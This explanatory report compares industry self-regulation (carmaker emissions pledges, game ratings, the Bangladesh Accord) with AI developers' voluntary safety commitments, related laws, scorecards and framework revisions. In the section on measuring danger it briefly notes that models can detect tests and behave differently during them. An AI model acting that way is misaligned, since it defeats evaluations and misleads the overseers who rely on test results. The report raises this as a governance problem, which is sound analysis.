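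The carmakers faced no fines, but the Commission had warned that it would propose a law if they fell short. They did. Emissions from new cars sold in the EU fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, so the industry as a whole made roughly 70% of the promised cut:

(186 − 154) / (186 − 140) ≈ 0.70.

Some of that would have happened anyway, because fuel prices rose and buyers switched to diesel.

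The pledge applied to the association's average, so no single company was responsible for meeting it. A maker of heavy cars could hope that the makers of small ones would bring the average down. In Dawson and Segerson's model, firms that miss the target start paying a tax. The carmakers missed theirs in 2008 and gained several years, because the law that replaced the pledge was adopted in 2009 and took effect in stages between 2012 and 2015. Its limit of 130 grams was also looser than the 120 grams that the EU had originally wanted by 2010 at the latest.

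The law gave each manufacturer its own target and a fine for every gram above it. New cars reached the 130-gram average in 2013, two years early. Emissions fell by about 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2013, twice as fast as under the pledge. A recession and new car taxes also pushed buyers toward smaller cars, which weakens the evidence that fines caused the faster decline. The figures also overstate the improvement, because they came from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and emissions on the road widened during these years.

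### Video game ratings

In 1993 US senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to regulate them. The industry responded in 1994 by creating the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which gives each game an age rating. An M rating means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over.

Publishers have little choice about taking part, since console makers and most large shops refuse unrated games. The board can also fine a publisher that hides violent or sexual content. Shops are under less pressure. They promise not to sell M-rated games to children under 17, but generally break no law if they do.

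The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into the shops to try to buy M-rated games. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded. The figure fell to 69% in 2003, 42% in 2006, 20% in 2008 and 13% in 2010, and was still 13% in 2012. Few codes have produced such a large change on a measure the industry didn't control.

The FTC also had teenagers try to buy music with a parental warning label, which provides a rough comparison with games. They succeeded 85% of the time in 2000, the same rate as for games, and 64% of the time in 2010. Music shops faced the same undercover checks as game shops but improved much less, so the checks alone can't explain the improvement in games.

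Game sellers had more to fear from legislators. Several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors. Courts kept striking these laws down, but the Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2011. Large game retailers also trained their staff and ran their own checks. With only two products to compare, we can't tell which of these mattered more. The figures also measure only what happens at the till, and a child who is turned away can still borrow the game or ask a parent to buy it.

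### The Bangladesh Accord

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, clothing brands and labor unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered more than 1,600 factories. Engineers working for the Accord inspected the factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards and published the results for each one.

A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand in the Accord. The brands had obligations too, such as making sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a brand didn't meet them, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the ruling. The unions brought two cases and settled both. In one, a brand agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers.

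When the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many repairs were late. The repairs included the kind of expensive building work that did not visibly improve in Boudreau's experiment with safety committees. No similar group of factories went without inspections, so nobody knows how many repairs owners would have made anyway after the disaster.

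The Accord's arbitration clause, which most sets it apart from other codes, may not be the main reason its factories made repairs. The rival Alliance of American retailers, which had no unions among its signatories, reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two groups counted repairs separately and covered different factories, so the figures don't show that the Alliance did better. They do suggest that factories in both groups were responding mainly to the threat that many buyers would stop ordering at the same time.

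Arbitration addresses a different risk, that brands will lose interest. A brand can easily promise to support repairs while the collapse is in the news and then move its orders elsewhere. The unions could use arbitration to hold it to the promise for five years.

### Do these count as self-regulation?

In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place calls INPO a "self-regulator". The description is fair, since companies help write the standards, supply many of the inspectors and agree to go beyond the law. The carmakers' pledge and the game ratings also count as self-regulation, because the government measured the results but let the industry decide what to promise. The Accord fits the description least well. Unions helped write it and could enforce it, so it was closer to a contract between two sides than a code that one side wrote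 for itself.

None of the four qualifies as self-regulation if the term means that nobody outside the industry has any power over the outcome, but few successful codes would meet that standard. In the article for the Tuck School of Business, King finds that effective programs rely on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

The carmakers faced such a threat for a decade and still missed their target, so how the threat affects each company also seems to matter. The threatened law would have applied to the whole industry, whatever any one carmaker had done. By contrast, a nuclear company with a bad grade pays a higher premium itself, and under the Accord a factory that refused repairs lost its own orders. Game shops are a less clear case, because a state law would have applied to all of them, but the FTC's later surveys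 published results for individual chains.

The insurer was probably the main reason companies stayed in INPO, and peer pressure may have been enough to improve those that were willing to listen. Philadelphia Electric was not willing, and it improved only after an order from the NRC.

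## What AI developers have promised, and what stands behind the promises

AI developers have no equivalent of the chemical association or the nuclear institute, which each have one set of rules that a firm must follow to remain a member. They made some of their promises jointly, at the invitation of governments, and wrote the rest individually as company policies. None of these promises came with a penalty for breaking it. New laws in California, New York and the European Union allow fines for breaking some of them, but the American laws mostly require a company to follow whatever policies it chose to write.

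### Promises that governments arranged

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments that their executives had negotiated with federal officials. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

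Some of the commitments are specific enough to check. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to carry out "red-teaming", in which staff and outside experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Other commitments, such as prioritizing research on AI's risks to society and helping with climate change, are so loose that no outsider could show a company had broken them.

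The promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover almost every leading model released since. If it means the day a model comes out, they don't cover a model that is only the second-best in the world.

The document doesn't say who will check the promises, what happens if a company breaks one, or how they can be changed. The companies said only that they intended to keep the promises in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had promised to test their models but had not explained how the results would affect decisions to release them.

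Ee and O'Brien also wondered whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. The White House called them a first step toward binding rules, which gave companies some reason to expect a law. That threat has since receded. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that in January 2025 the new administration revoked the AI safety requirements its predecessor had set by executive order.

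At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. This time the companies promised to act on what they found. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it will keep the risks below them. If it can't do so, it must not develop or deploy the model.

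Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed one. It must explain how outsiders help check its conduct, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. It may change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons.

Suppose a company's threshold is that a model may not raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by more than 20 percentage points. In tests, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 34% succeed with it:

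34 − 10 = 24 points.

The company could add safeguards or withhold the model. The text arguably also allows it to raise the threshold to 25 points and publish its reasons, though that would defeat the threshold's purpose. Chemical companies had similar freedom under Responsible Care, where they were asked to reduce risks by whatever amount they judged appropriate.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most recent joint promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that the accord leaves room for federal legislation. Basu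 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits go beyond what companies promised in 2023 or 2024, but a "morally binding" accord has no legal force.

### Policies that companies write for themselves

The Seoul commitments require each company to publish a frontier safety framework stating which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Some companies had begun publishing these in September 2023. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments and 12 developers had published frameworks.

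A framework resembles Monsanto's environmental targets more than it resembles Responsible Care, because one company writes it and can change it alone. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several commitments. Rost points out that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. The frameworks also have no common threshold for a dangerous capability, so two companies could get identical test results and make opposite decisions while both followed their own policies.

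Rost rated six ways of governing AI against six criteria drawn from political theory, such as accountability and resilience. Voluntary commitments did worst, failing four criteria. The ratings are one person's judgment, and Rost treats the patterns in them as hypotheses. But Rost's complaint that companies define safety and then judge whether they have achieved it follows directly from the documents.

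Competition makes these policies harder to keep. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is a reasonable response to free riding, since the public gains little if one company holds back a model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one. But it also means that the least careful developer could lead others to weaken their commitments.

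The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a trade association for frontier safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the 2023 commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Ee and O'Brien list its aims as identifying best practices and enabling independent, standardized evaluations. Members could use the Forum to adopt a binding code and sanction those that break it. So far they have used it to share research and information, and have not adopted such a code.

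Antitrust law might limit such a code anyway, as it limited the chemical association's. Ee and O'Brien suggest that the White House's endorsement could ease antitrust worries about companies sharing safety information. An agreement to punish a competitor, or to jointly delay better products, would carry much more legal risk.

### Laws that hold a company to its own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made the framework a legal duty for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the most computationally demanding models. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and they must follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including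 when a company fails to follow its own framework.

Rost says that SB 53 covers reporting and not deployment. The law doesn't let California block a release, but the state can seek a fine if a company releases a model that its own framework required it to withhold. The company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first. In the example above, the company would break the law by releasing the model while the 20-point threshold was in force, but it could lawfully raise the threshold to 25 points first if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

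The fine is also small for companies of this size. If delaying a model by a month would cost $100 million in sales, a company would save money by releasing it and paying a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The law probably deters companies more through embarrassment, because a breach the attorney general had proved in court would be hard to explain to customers and governments.

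New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let a court judge the safeguards themselves, but the governor's amendments removed it.

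Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about something that matters to them, and a false safety promise could qualify. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. But the law doesn't require a company to promise anything, and a promise about bioweapons may matter little to someone choosing a chatbot.

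Laws that punish broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less, as lawyers for the Canadian chemical executives saw. An AI company's lawyers could respond to SB 53 by replacing "we will not deploy" with "we will consider whether to deploy".

The European Union goes furthest toward enforcing what developers promise. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act.

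Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × 50 = $1.5 billion,

or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. If a company raised its threshold from 20 to 25 points without a good reason, the Commission could decide that its safeguards were inadequate.

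In practice the Commission may defer to companies. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act relies heavily on industry standards and discretion, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that enforcement needs. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts, until December 2027 or later. The rules for general-purpose models are separate, but the delay suggests that the rest of the timetable could change too.

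The US government also asks for access to leading models before release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days with each model, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order said the framework was not a license. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

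Withdrawing a company's best products is a far heavier penalty than a $1 million fine, and it can apply whether or not the company has promised anything. But companies can adjust their conduct to avoid a penalty only if they know what would trigger it. In November, the administration was still keeping the details of its AI testing framework from the public, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

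### Set against chemicals and nuclear power

On paper, AI developers now face more legal pressure to keep their promises than the chemical companies in Responsible Care did in the 1990s, but far less than nuclear operators do.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | Nuclear institute (INPO) | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Expulsion possible but never used | Higher premiums and possible loss of insurance; the regulator can close a plant | None in the joint commitments; fines in California and the EU |
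| Outside monitors | Optional review of management systems from 1994 | Federal inspectors, alongside the institute's own | Some companies admit evaluators by choice; governments test some models |
| Measurable outcomes | None in the code, but a public record of emissions | Plant grades (secret), shutdowns, radiation doses | No agreed measure; each company sets its own thresholds |
| Threat of law | Strong when the code began; the law later caught up with much of it | A regulator already in place | Laws in force in California and the EU; no general federal law |
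| Number of firms | About 180 to 190 | Every US plant operator | 20 signed at or after Seoul; 12 frameworks by December 2025 |

The small number of AI developers should make cooperation easier. In the ten-firm example, a firm that shirked saved $5 million and lost only its tenth of a $10 million benefit. With *n* firms, the gain from shirking is

5 − 10/*n* million dollars.

That comes to $4.95 million with 190 firms, about the size of the chemical association, but only $3 million with five. Firms in a smaller group have less reason to shirk, but they still have some. The example also assumes that a firm saves the same amount by shirking whatever the size of the industry. An AI developer that releases a powerful model months before its competitors might gain much more than the cost of the safeguards.

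The signatories also don't include every important developer. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign at Seoul. Nuclear operators similarly worried about the worst plant among them, but every American operator joined INPO and had the same regulator.

The governments that test AI models have less authority than the nuclear regulator that closed Peach Bottom, which could demand access to a plant, require changes or shut it down. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated several companies' models before release, but only when the companies allowed it. Rost notes that the institute can't demand access, require changes or stop a release.

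Nuclear operators also depend on INPO for their insurance, and nothing in the AI commitments puts similar pressure on developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has graded leading developers on safety since December 2024, but a developer doesn't need a good grade to get insurance for its models.

### No public record to compare

AI has nothing comparable to the Toxics Release Inventory, which let researchers compare Responsible Care's members with other firms. A developer's safety report describes tests the developer chose for its own model, and a competitor may have run different ones.

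Measuring the danger is also harder. Rost compares AI testing with international nuclear inspections, in which inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but can't prove that it is unable to, because a better prompt might bring the ability out. Models can also often detect tests and may behave differently during them. The engineers in Gujarat could visit a plant unannounced, but evaluators can't count on surprise if the model can recognize a test.

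Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures from inside AI companies: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations verify such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

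The terms of access affect how much of an outside assessment readers can check. An early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. These terms were more open than those of Responsible Care in the 1990s, when each company decided who saw its verification report. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't check the evidence behind it.

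### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure for comparing developers' progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the argument that "perplexity" could inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next in a test passage, then

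perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

(Models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Suppose a model gave the first word of a two-word passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

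Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits based partly on this number. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed such limits a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

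This would put a number in AI developers' promise itself, which Responsible Care never had. The measure also reflects improvements that a limit on computing power would not. Tenobrus, a METR commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because companies increasingly get more out of the same computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. This is the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback to do things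 such as write code and solve science problems, and perplexity doesn't measure it at all.

Suppose companies agree not to go below a perplexity of 3 on some test text. One company could stop pretraining at 3.1 and spend the computing power it saved on reinforcement learning. Its model might become much better at finding security flaws while its official perplexity stayed at 3.1. The company could also leave text resembling the test text out of the training data, which would raise the perplexity without making the model much less capable elsewhere. An AI company near the limit would want to report a high number, unlike a polluter, which wants to report a low one.

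Companies would also need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which it can't share with competitors without revealing secrets and letting them train on it. An outside body could keep a test text secret and run every company's models on it. That would address differences between the tests and some kinds of gaming, but not the shift to reinforcement learning.

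Even an honestly reported perplexity figure would measure a model's general ability, not the harm it does. The chemical equivalent would be a record of how much phosgene a plant stores, rather than how much escapes. Such a record can be useful, because a plant without phosgene can't leak any, but it doesn't show how well the plant maintains its valves. The proposal therefore ties each limit to safeguards. Companies would still have to agree on how to judge those safeguards, because perplexity doesn't measure them.

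Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI. The Toxics Release Inventory avoided this problem by requiring every large plant to report. Two companies have now published their figures voluntarily, but others can study those figures without revealing anything in return.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require some of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build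 the next one.

Under these proposals, unlike the voluntary commitments, an embedded evaluator could see whether a company followed its framework, and the government could stop training instead of fining the company afterwards. But the findings from Gujarat suggest that it matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether anyone repeats their work. An evaluator whom the company can replace has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors had under the old system.

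Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take without a law requiring them. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Nobody outside the company can enforce these steps, although Amodei hopes to formalize such steps over time.

Amodei bases his case for acting alone on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take an interest in it. This argument applies the club theory of codes to employees instead of customers. Skilled researchers are scarce, so companies may well care more about their opinion than about a customer's. However, the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence,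 and companies that take an interest in a practice may not adopt it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. One way is to support rules that only big companies can afford to follow. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they take 0.04% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion and 20% at one that brings in $100 million.

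Legislators can largely avoid that problem by exempting small companies, as California did with its $500 million threshold. The waiting period is harder to assess. If it applied only to companies with the strongest models, it would hold Anthropic back more than most and give others time to catch up. If it applied to every developer whose next model was much stronger than its last, it could protect the leaders from being overtaken.

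Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's original September plan. He agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse and wants companies to be regulated, but he objects to the industry policing itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might sincerely want a slower race and also profit from it.

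The proposals could be sound even if they are self-interested. A company that wants to be careful has good reason to support a law that binds its competitors, since they could otherwise benefit from its restraint without showing any themselves. Nuclear operators backed INPO for a similar reason. A bill's details would be better evidence of regulatory capture than its backer's motives. The relevant details are whether Anthropic could choose its own evaluators and whether the government could block Anthropic's training as easily as a competitor's.

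## Whether AI developers have kept their commitments

AI developers have kept many of the promises that take little effort to keep and are easy to check, such as publishing reports on new models. But eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework for severe risks by late 2025, and four of the leading developers have weakened their promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. It is still unknown whether the promises changed what any company did, because nobody has properly compared the signatories with their own earlier conduct or with similar companies that didn't sign.

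### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year after the first group. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024.

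Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them. Random scoring would have produced about 50% agreement, so many of the answers were debatable. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and blamed many of them on the commitments' vague wording.

OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The detailed scores average 53%, though a conference abstract of the paper gives 52% and the published abstract 54%. The table shows how the 16 companies did on each commitment.

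| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 |

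Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The paper's abstract gives a lower average for the commitment to secure them, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which the introduction lists among the zeros but the table of scores gives full marks. Either way, weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments.

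A company may have scored zero because it did nothing or because it did not disclose what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing a security system can help someone trying to steal model weights. Some companies that scored zero barely develop models and have few weights to protect. Still, at least one company answered each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

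High scores can mislead too. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling them, although the eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they already had a commercial reason to, because describing those capabilities is how they sell the models.

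A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review put questions to the seven original signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This roughly matches the scores, except on red-teaming, where the nine later signatories lower the average.

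### Why Forum members scored higher

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher (69%) than those that signed that September (45%).

These are largely the same result, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average, so signing early was associated with a higher score only among Forum members.

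The Forum's members are also the largest developers of frontier models. They had safety teams, research budgets and people to write long reports before the Forum existed. This is the same selection bias that complicates the studies of Responsible Care. Suppose that members would have scored 60% just before they signed and the other companies 27%. The members' improvement relative to the others would then be

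(74 − 60) − (41 − 27) = 0 points.

Nobody knows the real earlier scores, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

Membership also raised the scores directly. One of the 30 questions asked whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and joining the Forum was usually enough to earn the point. This accounts for about 3 points of the 33-point gap. The Forum has also published technical guidance on carrying out safety commitments, which may have helped more, but the scores can't show whether anyone followed it.

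### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the clearest case of companies missing a commitment, because it is much easier to judge whether a company has published a document than whether it has "empowered" its safety staff.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed, including all three Chinese ones. This matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung also count as failures. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version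 in August 2025.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, the lowest. A framework combining the best answer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks fell well short of commitments that other companies had already made.

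The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

These grades measure companies' written policies, not their conduct. A company could score well without keeping any of its promises, while careful engineering would not rescue the score of a company with a vague policy. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to make because nobody is pressing them to follow through.

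### Grading the companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses conduct as well as documents. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. They used public material and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

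Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell how much they disagreed. The grades also cover much more than commitments, so a company could keep every commitment it had made and still get an F for having made too few.

Wang and colleagues based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the index's December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had added questions and companies, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. IBM led with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The Forum's members finished in the middle, although they had taken the top six places for the White House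 commitments.

Scorecards often rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company's rank depends heavily on whether the grader counts promises, disclosures or research.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, which they call a "moving goalpost". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its judgment is not neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing successive versions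 of the companies' frameworks.

### How Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks

Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count, but version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", according to Stelling and colleagues. Version 3.0 also omits the names of the three councils that could review the company's decisions, and it lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

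The new version is vaguer but also broader. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding sections on manipulation, on models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and on models used only inside the company.

xAI's changes mostly went in one direction. In its February 2025 draft it committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. In the August version it "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing of safeguards is gone. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. By the time xAI removed them, it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's limits.

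Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company may learn that a threshold was badly set, or may simplify a document while keeping its internal rules strict. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a change corrects a problem or weakens the commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it up to July 2026, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic explains its changes at length.

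In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to missing some of its own requirements during the first year. It finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic says that the extra days produced better tests and that the lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay matters little, and rushed tests may well be worse, but Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending it to six months.

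In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and began applying the standard to its models the same month. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* questioned whether a policy that a company can revise at will is worth much. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic can't revise the policy at will, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable.

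The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 drops this language. Anthropic now lists safeguards that it will maintain whatever its competitors do. It also recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but states in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

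Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and noted that RAND, a research organization, considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build such safeguards while its competitors carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced.

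That argument is the ten-firm problem again, and it is a sound reason not to promise a unilateral pause. But competition was already intense in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and hoped others would follow.

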